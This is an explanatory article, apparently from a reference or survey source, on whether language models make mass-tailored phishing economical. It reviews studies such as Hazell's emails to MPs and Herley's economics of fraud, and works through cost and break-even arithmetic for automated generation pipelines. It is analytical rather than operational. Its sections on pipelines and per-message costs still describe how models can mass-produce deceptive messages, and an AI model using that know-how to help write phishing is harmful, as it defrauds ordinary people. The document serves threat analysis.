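# Can language models mass-produce tailored attacks? The evidence from automated phishing

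## Mass phishing, targeted phishing and the cost of human effort

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to make someone click a link, give up a password or send money. The sender usually poses as someone the recipient already deals with, such as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm. Email is the classic channel, but attackers also use text messages, social media and phone calls. Language models can now write fluent messages on request, so security researchers are asking whether an attacker can profitably send a different, convincing message to every person on a long list. The answer depends partly on the economics of phishing before language models.

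Definitions of phishing vary slightly. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) is an industry association that collects reports of phishing from its members and the public. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) uses the word only for the theft of consumers' personal data and financial credentials through "social engineering" (manipulating people) and "technical subterfuge" (such as planting malicious software). APWG and the FBI use a separate label, business email compromise, when an attacker impersonates a colleague or supplier and persuades an employee to wire money. The broader definition in the opening sentence covers both kinds of attack, but most official statistics count them separately.

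In generic phishing, every recipient gets the same message, while in spear phishing the attacker writes a message for one recipient using facts about that person. For example, a generic message might tell a hundred thousand people that a parcel is waiting and that they should confirm their address. A tailored message might greet the volunteer treasurer of a village choir by name, mention Saturday's concert and ask her to look over the invoice for the hall. Each message has a pretext, an invented situation that gives the recipient a reason to believe it. The parcel pretext will seem irrelevant to most people but natural to the few who are expecting a parcel. The choir pretext fits only the treasurer, and someone had to find out about the concert before writing it.

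*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) divides tailoring, which many researchers call "personalization", into four levels according to how much the sender knows. It illustrates them with a fictional notice that an employer is moving its staff-scheduling workspace. At the lowest level, the notice mentions only the workplace. The second level adds the recipient's name and job title, the third refers to the schedules that this employee coordinates, and the highest adds a named coworker and a project the two of them share. A wrong detail can reveal that the message is fake.

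Two rates describe how well a campaign does. The click rate is the share of recipients who press the link. Companies measure it by sending their own staff harmless imitation phishing, and it is usually low. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives a median of 1.4 percent for simulated email campaigns and 2 percent for simulated phone campaigns. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker. A person who clicks may close the page without typing anything, or the bank may stop the transfer. The conversion rate is much harder to measure, because researchers can count clicks in an experiment with consenting organisations but can't take the participants' money.

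### Reach against tailoring

For most of the history of phishing, an attacker had to choose between sending one crude message to many people and sending careful messages to a few, because each careful message took so much work. Somebody had to look up the choir treasurer, work out what she would find believable, and write it. If that takes half an hour, one person working a forty-hour week produces 80 messages. The parcel message takes perhaps an afternoon to write, and sending a million copies is hardly more work than sending a thousand.

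Economists would describe the difference in terms of fixed and marginal costs. A fixed cost, such as writing the parcel text or building the fake website behind the link, is the same however many messages the attacker sends. The marginal cost is the cost of sending one more message. Generic phishing has a modest fixed cost and a marginal cost close to zero. Spear phishing by hand has a marginal cost of half an hour's work, which stays about the same from the first message to the eightieth.

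One more message is worth sending if the click rate, times the conversion rate, times the average amount taken from a victim, exceeds the marginal cost of the message. (The campaign as a whole also has to earn back its fixed cost.) Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of recipients click on a generic message, 1 percent of clicks end in a successful fraud, and the average victim loses $1,000. Each message then earns 10 cents on average, which is plenty if it costs a fraction of a cent. If a hand-tailored message instead costs $10 of somebody's time, then with the same conversion rate and the same victims it would break even only if every recipient clicked. Tailoring might also raise the conversion rate, since a person who believes the story may go further along with it. But the simpler way to cover the cost is to choose richer targets. If a successful fraud brings in $100,000, the $10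 message breaks even at a click rate of 1 percent.

So attackers aimed spear phishing at people who were worth the effort, such as executives and staff who could authorise payments, and sent everyone else the generic parcel message. Francia and colleagues also treat targeting as a choice attackers make by weighing the cost of tailoring against the expected return.

Attackers often favor reach over tailoring, even when large sums are at stake. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed most of that volume to low-effort, generic opening messages. Attackers can also delay the more laborious work until a target replies. Fortra, a security company that supplies data to APWG, saw more cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which the attacker opens with an ordinary-looking business inquiry and sends the phishing link only to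 those who respond. This concentrates human effort on a small group, which eases the trade-off between reach and tailoring but does not remove it.

### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Given an instruction and some facts, it produces new text that follows the instruction and uses the facts. People use these models to draft letters, summarise documents and write software. The same skill can be used for fraud, because a model that can write a considerate note to a choir treasurer about a hall booking needs little additional ability to write a deceptive one.

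Most people use a language model through a company's website or app, where the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot see what those users ask for and cannot take the model back.

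A language model helps most with this trade-off when it is built into ordinary software. A program can describe a message as a set of fields, such as the target, the pretext and the language. The attack space is the set of all attacks that result from filling in those fields. Its size is the product of the number of options for each field, so 1,000 targets, 10 pretexts and 5 languages give 50,000 combinations. Listing these combinations was always easy, but turning each one into a message that a particular person would believe took a human writer. A generation pipeline is software that takes a list of targets and produces a tailored message for each without a person writing it. If such a pipeline works, the attacker has a fixed cost in place of a high cost per message. Building the pipeline takes skill and time, but it removes the half-hour of work per message, and the ten-dollar message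 from the example above might cost a few cents. How far real pipelines achieve this, and whether their messages are good enough to matter, are empirical questions.

### How much phishing there is

Three bodies publish the figures that most writers on phishing rely on, and they count complaints, breaches and websites respectively.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. "Phishing/Spoofing" was the most common category, with 191,561 complaints, or nearly one in five, but it ranked thirteenth by losses, at $215.8 million, or about 1 percent of the total. Business email compromise accounted for only 24,768 complaints but $3.05 billion in losses. The average reported loss per complaint was roughly $1,100 for phishing and $123,000 for business email compromise.

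The smaller figure shouldn't be read as the full cost of phishing, because a password stolen in March may lead to an emptied account in June, which the victim may well report under another heading. Trends in complaints are also hard to interpret. Strozniak (2026), in *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, reports that phishing complaints fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and then barely moved. Over the same two years, the FBI's count of phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Phishing itself is unlikely to have shrunk by a third overall while growing seventeenfold among older people. Changes in who reports, or in how complainants and the FBI fill in the categories and ages, seem likelier to explain much of the difference.

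Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers breaches of organisations over roughly the year to autumn 2025, so it doesn't count private people who lose savings to fake bank messages. It draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces, and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which data is known to have reached someone unauthorised. Attackers got in through phishing in 16 percent of them, the same share as a year earlier. They exploited software vulnerabilities in 31 percent and abused stolen credentials in 13 percent, and some of those credentials presumably came from earlier phishing. Verizon lists "pretexting" separately, at 6 percent. It uses the term for building a trusted relationship through a made-up scenario, often over the phone, which is narrower than the everyday sense in which every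 phishing message has a pretext.

APWG counts each unique phishing site as one "attack", however many messages lead to it. It recorded 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.1 percent from the first. APWG describes this as its highest quarterly total since the third quarter of 2025, but its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* gives 892,494 for that quarter. The last higher quarterly total was 1,130,393, in the second quarter of 2025. The annual total barely changed, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025 (APWG, 2026).

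The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* page lists 1,450,117 attacks for May to July 2026, about a third more than APWG found in a period that overlaps by two months. Counts of messages rather than sites are far higher. THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted 7.3 billion email phishing threats in the third quarter of 2026, with September 41 percent above August.

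None of these headline totals separates tailored messages from generic ones. APWG's count is especially unsuited to this, because a pipeline that wrote a million individual messages, all leading to one fake login page, would add only one attack to it. APWG also publishes the number of phishing emails with different subject lines, which is closer to a measure of variety. That number fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. Such large swings within a year are probably due in large part to how the reports reach APWG, which notes that mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it. Francia and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably determine from the official reports whether phishing is becoming more or less targeted, because the reports measure such different things.

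### Plausibility, performance and observed use

If the official counts can't settle the matter, we need other evidence, and it helps to be clear about what each piece can establish. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a scheme for this. Josh Goldstein worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Girish Sastry at OpenAI. To judge how likely people are to use a given AI system, X, for a given malicious purpose, Y, they divide the inquiry into three stages.

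The plausibility stage tests whether X can do Y at all, even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to get the harmful result. Goldstein and Sastry don't require definitive proof, and would accept a system that can do something close to Y if modest improvements might let it do Y. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or given the system the right tools. This stage is fairly easy for phishing, because the harmful output is short, ordinary-looking prose, and researchers were already testing language models on it in 2023.

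Goldstein and Sastry list several aspects of performance, or how well a system does a task: quality, robustness, cost-effectiveness and improvement over other methods, including unaided human work. For tailored phishing, the measures are the marginal cost of a message, its click rate and its conversion rate. Automated tailored messages also need to be compared with both the careful messages a person would have written and crude ones that cost almost nothing. Tests vary widely in realism. Francia and colleagues told their 180 participants that the emails were simulated and asked what they would do. This protects participants and allows fine comparisons between levels of tailoring, but saying you would click is not the same as clicking in a busy inbox.

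Observed use is evidence that people actually use language models for phishing. It comes from AI companies that monitor their own services, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects, because criminals try to keep their methods secret and investigators see only the ones who slip up or use a monitored service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company. Victims can't reliably identify AI use either, because a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. The FBI marked 803 of its 191,561 phishing complaints in 2025 as related to AI, or 0.4 percent. That could mean that few phishers use language models, or that few recipients can tell when they do.

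## The case that tailored attacks can now be sent to everyone

Some researchers expect the old choice between reach and tailoring to disappear, because software could produce a separate message for every person an attacker can reach. Their argument has five premises:

1. An attacker can describe a phishing attack as a record with fields, such as the target, the pretext, the supposed sender and the language.
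2. Software can list such records without limit.
3. A language model can turn each record into a plausible message with no person involved.
4. The results come back as data, so the attacker sees who clicked and can use that to choose the next records.
5. Handling one more record costs less than the attacker can expect to earn from it.

If all five are true, every additional tailored message is profitable, and the attacker has no reason to leave anyone out. The choir treasurer would get a message about Saturday's concert because sending it would cost almost nothing, as with the parcel messages she already gets.

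Researchers have described attacks as records before. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021) sets out a formal vocabulary for attacks that manipulate people, with the target, the medium and the method as separate concepts. Listing the combinations is simple arithmetic, but the rest of the argument depends on facts that researchers have to test. A model's messages might need a human editor, the attacker might not be able to tell a pretext that nobody believed from a message that nobody received, and the money from victims might not cover the costs. Someone or something also has to fill in the fields accurately, because mentioning a "concert on Saturday" only helps the attacker if there is a concert that day.

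Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the risk depends on what a model can do, whether criminals adopt that capability, and how much harm they do with it. But they name lower costs and the ability to target many victims at once as reasons for criminals to adopt a new tool, and mass tailoring would offer both.

### What a list of 100,000 attacks shows

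Five fields with ten possible values each give 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 100,000, different records, although a person only has to write fifty values. A sixth field with ten values brings the total to a million. In general, *k* fields with *n* values each require *k* × *n* entries and give *n* to the power *k* records, so the number of records grows far faster than the work of writing the values.

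*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of attacks based on public social media data, combined seven attack types, five categories of context and three users. Each of the five models it compared generated one sample for each combination, 105 in all, at a cost of a fraction of a cent per email.

If one of the five fields is the target, the 100,000 records cover only ten people, with 10,000 ways of approaching each. An attacker can't send one person 10,000 messages and remain believable. The attacker's reach therefore depends on the number of targets, and the other fields provide options for the one message, or perhaps the few, that each target receives. Having many options helps only if some work better than others and the attacker can tell which.

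Two different records can still produce much the same email. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes a set of artificial phishing emails for research, written by a model and repeatedly reviewed and edited by people. The paper warns that without that work, such collections can become "overly template-like". A hundred thousand records might therefore yield far fewer messages that a reader would recognise as different.

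Messages that do differ may still persuade about equally well. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, each additional level of personal detail raised the average convincingness rating by only 2.4 points out of 100. The odds that a participant said they intended to click rose by 28 percent per level, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. That gain is noticeable, but much smaller than the difference between a generic greeting and a message that mentions a coworker and a shared project might suggest. Participants' explanations suggest that the gain was limited because details that matched their jobs and routines made a message more believable, but wrong or vague ones made it suspicious, and a program that fills in fields mechanically will produce both kinds.

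Finding the better records by trial and error would take many messages. At the median click rate of 1.4 percent in companies' simulated email campaigns, an attacker gets one click for every 71 messages. Averaging one click per record across the 100,000 records would therefore take about seven million messages, and one click is far too little to rank one record above another. The attacker would have to assume that what works for one record also works for similar ones, which is often reasonable but also needs testing.

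### From a forecast to a demonstration

People expected mass spear phishing before language models made it realistic. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) tried to anticipate how people might misuse AI over the following five years. The 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and civil society groups, and many had met at a workshop in Oxford in 2017.

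*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) starts from two properties of AI systems. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. When an attack depends on skilled labour, a system with both properties should let more people carry it out, let existing attackers do so more often, and make more targets worth attacking. Spear phishing is a leading example in the report. If software did part of the research and writing, attackers could be less selective and might not even need to speak the target's language.

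Brundage and colleagues also thought that attackers operating on a large scale could collect large datasets of results and use them to adjust their tactics. This might more than make up for both the lack of skilled human attention to each target and defenders' ability to learn what an attack looks like.

This was a forecast of what would happen "absent the development of adequate defenses", and in early 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Their evidence was a handful of experiments by security researchers. In one small test, a system from the company ZeroFox wrote tailored Twitter messages six times faster than a person and achieved a similar click rate, but building it took considerable expertise and it could only produce basic tweets.

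*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) showed how much easier it had become to tailor phishing emails. Hazell used language models to generate a different email for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. A model first condensed public text about each MP into a short biography, then wrote an email that drew on details such as the MP's party, constituency and interests. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's cheaper model, and a few cents with more advanced models. Hazell, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the key steps.

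The same setup could be reused for later campaigns with little extra effort. Hazell observed that the average cost of an email therefore approaches the cost of running the model as campaigns grow. If the setup costs *F* and each of *N* messages costs *c*, the average is *F*/*N* + *c*. For example, if the setup takes $500 worth of someone's time and each message costs one cent, the average is about 84 cents for 600 messages and about 1.1 cents for 600,000.

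Hazell connects this to computer scientist Cormac Herley's 2010 distinction between scalable attacks and attacks that cost extra for each target. Because few people are rich, lowering the cost per target makes many more people worth attacking. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a successful fraud must bring in $100,000 to break even if each message costs $10, but only $100 if each message costs one cent, and most people with a bank account have that much to lose.

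Hazell never sent the emails, though, so the experiment produced no click rate. The evidence that they were realistic is Hazell's own reading, and Hazell conceded that parts were "exaggerated or contrived". In Goldstein and Sastry's scheme, the experiment establishes plausibility and provides one measure of performance, the cost of writing the emails.

MPs are also an odd group on which to test whether attackers can target everyone. They were already worth half an hour of an attacker's time, and each has an encyclopedia page, so volunteers had already done the research. A pipeline aimed at the choir treasurer, who has no such page, would have to find its facts elsewhere and might confuse her with someone of the same name.

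### Breadth and depth together

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from phishing to cybercrime in general. The researchers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon University, describe the same trade-off between depth (great effort on one valuable target, such as a bank) and breadth (an attack that works on millions of people who are each worth little to an attacker). They argue that language models could allow both at once, exposing ordinary people to the kind of targeted attack that a bank faces.

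They use a simple formula for the value of an attack, adapted from earlier work on the economics of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays):

value = profit per exploit × number affected − development cost

An "exploit" here is one successful use of the attack. The attacker can raise the value by making more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less on preparation. Ransomware does well because nearly everyone wants their files back, so one crude demand works on many people. Some victims probably have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect, but finding it used to take human work for each machine, so attackers who looked for it would have reached fewer people.

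The formula also explains why attackers neglect small groups. A program with 10,000 users probably costs less to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers concentrate on popular software. The same applies to pretexts. A story that only the forty members of a village choir would believe may take as long to write as one about a parcel delivery, so until recently nobody would have bothered to write it. If a model can invent the choir story for a fraction of a cent, forty targets may be enough to make the attack worthwhile.

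Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals can leave language models unsupervised even though the models make mistakes, because criminals can tolerate errors that a hospital or a bank could not. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses about 10 percent of the value and keeps the rest. The premise about unattended writing therefore requires much less, since the messages only have to be good enough on average. For phishing, this argument is a little too strong, because a failed message can harm the rest of the campaign. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this problem for malicious software that spreads by writing to a victim's contacts, where one contact who isn't fooled may warn the victim.

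They conclude that each of the attacks they introduce was probably too expensive "for now". The clearest figures come from an experiment that used half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which have long been public, as a substitute for stolen mail. Older software could search the whole collection for passwords and similar secrets for $1.50. The most cost-efficient language models found about twice as many passwords, with fewer false alarms, but cost roughly $60 to $100. The extra results justified the expense only if a stolen password was worth more than about 40 cents. A harder task, working out the relationships between people from their whole correspondence, required a stronger model and would have cost several thousand dollars.

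These costs, however, come from having the models read half a million emails to find a few hundred useful items. A phishing message is a short text based on a few facts, so the Enron figures don't show that tailored phishing was too expensive in 2025. Carlini and colleagues judged that targeted phishing from an already infected computer was "likely viable today", but they didn't test this.

### What has happened to prices

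How long "for now" lasts depends largely on what it costs to run a model. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, with one price for the text a customer puts in and a higher one for the text that comes out. Carlini and colleagues expected steep declines on the basis of figures from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the task. (Carlini and colleagues give the same range as the fall over three years, which understates it.)

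Later estimates are lower but still large. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, accounted for newer models often using more tokens for the same job, and found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked prices on a large marketplace until October 2026 and found that, for models of equal capability and speed, the price fell by 71 percent a year, or a factor of about 3.4. Companies seldom changed the price of models already on sale, so nearly all of this fall came from new models, and a buyer has to keep switching to get the savings.

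There are exceptions. OpenAI introduced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to 20 cents in July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, followed in September at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two cheap models in the Enron password search, also cost ten cents per million input tokens in February 2025, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). At GPT-6 Luna's list price, the same search would cost about as much as it did then, though with a better model. But the stronger models of early 2025 cost around $3 per million input tokens, so if a 10-cent model can now do the harder Enron task, a $3,000 bill becomes about $100. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on a test of scientific knowledge,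 where the price of the highest level of performance fell by a factor of 31 per year and the price of the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Carlini and colleagues' caveat has weakened most for the attacks that were furthest from being profitable.

Writing an email is an easy task for a language model, and was already cheap in 2023. Suppose a model is given 1,000 tokens of instructions and facts and writes a 400-token email, or about 300 words. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, that costs 0.03 cents, or $300 for a million different emails. The newest and most powerful models have become more expensive to run, but a short email doesn't need them. Further price cuts will hardly matter because the cost is already so low.

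When messages cost this little to write, the fixed cost of building the pipeline matters more. Fred Heiding and colleagues write in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) that automation is almost always better for attackers than traditional phishing if they can recover the initial cost of development. How soon they recover it depends on how much more the tailored messages earn than generic ones. In the earlier illustration, the generic parcel message earned 10 cents per recipient. If tailoring raises the click rate from 1 percent to 1.5 percent and nothing else changes, each message earns about 5 cents more, and a pipeline that cost $20,000 pays for itself after some 400,000 messages. If the rate rises to only 1.1 percent, it takes about two million. If tailoring doesn't make people any more likely to click or to pay, the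 attacker never recovers the cost.

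## The case that writing was never the main obstacle

Sceptics can accept that a language model writes a convincing email for a fraction of a cent and still doubt that this changes much. They think crude messages already catch enough people to make money, and that the main obstacles for attackers are getting messages delivered, keeping fake websites online, getting into accounts and moving stolen money. They also point out that researchers demonstrate many attacks that criminals never bother to use.

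Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on a 2010 talk by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, attributes the survival of crude phishing to its low cost and the fact that it still works on some people, although most have learned to recognise it. That fits Microsoft's finding that low-effort, generic openings made up most business email compromise in early 2026, and attackers who already make money this way need a reason to start tailoring their messages.

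Herley's papers, written well before language models could produce a decent email, give the sceptical view much of its economic basis.

### Why effort per victim loses to mass production

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares an attacker whose costs barely depend on the number of targets with one who has to work on each target separately. Either attacker's reward is *N* × *Y* × *V*, where *N* is the number of people the attacker reaches, *Y* is the share of them who become victims, and *V* is the average loss per victim.

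The example uses a documented pharmacy spam campaign in which 350 million emails brought in about $2,800. A targeted attacker with $2,800 to spend, paying for an hour of minimum-wage work on each person, could reach 386 people, while the mass attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many.

A better success rate can't easily make up for this. Herley cites an experiment in which 16 percent of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72 percent for a targeted one. That is a 4.5-fold improvement, but a mass attacker with 100,000 times the reach would still be ahead by a factor of about 22,000, and the targeted attacker would have to take that much more from each victim. (Herley concedes that mass attacks sometimes succeed so rarely that a skilled targeted attacker might catch up on success rate alone. The pharmacy spam made one sale per 12.5 million emails.)

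So the targeted attacker needs rich victims and a way to tell who they are. Few people qualify. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 percent. Everyone else, including the choir treasurer, mostly escapes attacks that take individual effort, even if they are careless about security. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

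These arguments depend on how much it costs to give each target individual attention, which a generation pipeline might change. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley still classed spear phishing that uses facts about the target as "non-scalable", meaning that its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Strictly speaking, a large automated campaign also fits that description. With $500 of setup and one cent per message, as in the earlier example, doubling the campaign from 600,000 messages to 1.2 million raises the total cost from $6,500 to $12,500. But proportional growth limits an attacker much less when each message costs a cent than when it costs an hour's pay.

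Tailoring a mass campaign pays if it raises earnings per message by more than it raises costs. The pharmacy spam earned $0.000008 per email, so even a 4.5-fold improvement would have added only $0.000028. Writing an email with GPT-6 Luna costs $0.0003, about ten times the added earnings, so tailoring would lose money on this kind of spam even at 2026 prices.

Tailoring can pay off for fraud that earns more per message. If it raises earnings by a tenth, a 0.03-cent text pays for itself whenever the generic message earned more than 0.3 cents, and the parcel message in the earlier illustration earned 10 cents. For such fraud, Herley's argument starts to favour mass tailoring, because tailored attacks can now reach as many people as crude ones. However, the 0.03 cents covers only the writing, and someone still has to find out about the choir's concert.

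Another argument in the 2010 paper still applies when attacks are automated. Herley argues that mass production lowers the value of what attackers steal. If attackers need helpers to move money out of bank accounts, and helpers are scarce, a larger supply of stolen passwords makes each one worth less. Successful mass tailoring would increase that supply, so the first attackers to use it might earn much more than later ones.

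### Why an implausible message can pay

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why fraudsters who email promises of a share of a fortune so often mention Nigeria, the country readers most associate with the fraud. Of the emails collected on one website, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries.

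Herley's explanation is that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the fraudster's time. Many people who reply to a believable story will use up hours of that time and then realise the truth before they pay. An absurd story puts most of them off at the start, and the few who still reply are unusually likely to send money.

The paper treats this as a problem of telling two groups apart. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who won't. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

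*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1 percent of people would pay, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the fraudster has to be selective, which becomes much harder as potential victims become rarer. In one of Herley's calculations, a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure. The most profitable strategy then catches 82 percent of potential victims if one person in ten would pay, but 34 percent if one in a hundred would. A tenfold fall in potential victims therefore leads to a 24-fold fall in actual ones.

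This suggests that tailoring a message to be more convincing can make it less profitable, but the result depends on the cost of corresponding with the people who reply. Suppose a believable email draws 1,000 replies and 12 people pay $1,000 each, while an absurd one draws 50 replies and 8 people pay the same amount. If each correspondence costs $20 of somebody's time, the believable email loses $8,000 and the absurd one makes $7,000. If a language model handles each correspondence for ten cents, the believable email makes $11,900 and the absurd one about $8,000. With these numbers, the believable email is the better choice once a correspondence costs less than about $4.20. Herley's own analysis also implies that lower costs favor the believable email, since a fraudster who can correspond for free has no reason to avoid anyone.

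It is less clear whether models can take over the correspondence. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what people say about AI on cybercrime forums. They found people trying to automate chats in romance fraud and related schemes, but still relying on a good deal of human review. One forum user wrote in 2025 that the automated chats were easy to spot if the target asked a complicated question. Models have improved considerably since then, so this weakness may not have lasted.

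The filtering argument also applies mainly to fraud that requires a long correspondence. If the message leads to a fake login page, software collects the password, and nobody has to spend time on the victim until there is an account to empty. An absurd story might select for trusting people, but the attacker still wouldn't know whose bank will allow the transfer.

### The work that remains

Herley argued in a 2014 paper that the main difficulty is getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a transfer from the victim's account, often without knowing that it is stolen, and send the money on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does, which would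 explain reports that stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

More recent evidence also supports this view. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that the "boring" logistical work of administration, cashing out and managing customers was a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. In the first half of 2026, they repeatedly saw people announce that they had finished a software project with AI help and then complain that they couldn't make money from it.

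Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, and sorted them into six stages, from technical tools to laundering. The median laundering post drew four comments, compared with two or three at every other stage, and the researchers suggest that cashing out is complicated enough to need sustained troubleshooting. AI came up in 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments. Only eight of those were in the communities for exploiting banks and laundering money, compared with the 52 or so expected if mentions of AI were spread evenly. This suggests that AI had done little for the last stages of fraud by January 2026, when the data ends. It is weaker evidence about phishing messages, because someone who writes them with a model has no particular reason to mention it in a discussion of laundering.

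Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue from the supply of websites that writing emails is probably not the bottleneck. APWG's count of phishing attacks rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which APWG attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had no comparably visible effect, and the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing complaints in 2023. But APWG counts sites rather than messages, so losing free domain names would lower its count however many emails attackers were sending. The drop shows that attackers depended on cheap domain names, but not how much they would gain from easier writing.

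Tailoring can still be useful when there is a real bottleneck. A gang with enough mules for twenty transfers a month would prefer twenty large accounts to twenty small ones, and tailoring might help it reach the large ones. Bottlenecks can also be temporary. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion, up to the end of 2025, of using AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to run criminal businesses. In 2026 they found some, mostly about automating dull administration and the behaviour of fake accounts. If administration limits these businesses, automating it could matter more than improving the prose. The researchers also list the production of "approach emails", the first messages in a fraud, among the few areas where AI is already causing real disruption.

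### From a capability to a threat

Lukošiūtė and Swanda complain more broadly that researchers treat what a model can do as a measure of danger, without asking what attackers need. In their view, attackers have reason to adopt a tool if it lowers costs, increases scale, is easy to use or is more likely to get past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't carry out attacks before.

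Attackers appear to have all four reasons to adopt model-written phishing emails, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged in January 2025 that few were using them. They suggest that the savings may be too small compared with the other work in a phishing operation, or that researchers may be testing the wrong skill. If Herley is right that some fraudsters make their emails absurd on purpose, a study of how convincing a model's emails are doesn't measure what those fraudsters need.

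Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested their approach on a different use, technical advice for hackers. Three leading models of the time answered at least 90 percent of 100 realistic questions and got between 33 and 55 percent right. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the answers mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also see a precedent in "adversarial examples", images with small, calculated changes that make software misidentify them. The landmark 2013 paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they know of no documented case in which criminals used such changes to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask instead. Hughes and colleagues likewise consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, partly because ready-made scripts may be cheaper than the new technique.

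The comparison with phishing is imperfect. Calculating an adversarial image takes expertise, whereas Hazell produced hundreds of tailored emails without any formal background in cybersecurity. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's doubts are also mostly about writing emails. In the same paper, they say that automating victim research and long conversations could let attackers pursue many people at once, which is much closer to what a full pipeline would do. They also acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities criminals will take up, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. Low adoption in January 2025 is weak evidence because the technology has since become cheaper and more capable.

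### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. What does one more tailored message cost, once the attacker has also paid to find accurate facts about the recipient and to deliver it?
2. How many more people fall for automatically tailored messages than for crude ones when they don't know they are in a test?
3. How many of the extra clicks end in money, and does the difficulty of cashing out limit the total?
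4. Can a model keep up a deceptive conversation until the target pays, and how much human help does it need?
5. Do criminals tailor messages automatically on a large scale, as far as investigators at security companies such as Proofpoint and Sophos can tell?
6. Do improvements in defences cancel whatever attackers gain?

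## What one more tailored message costs

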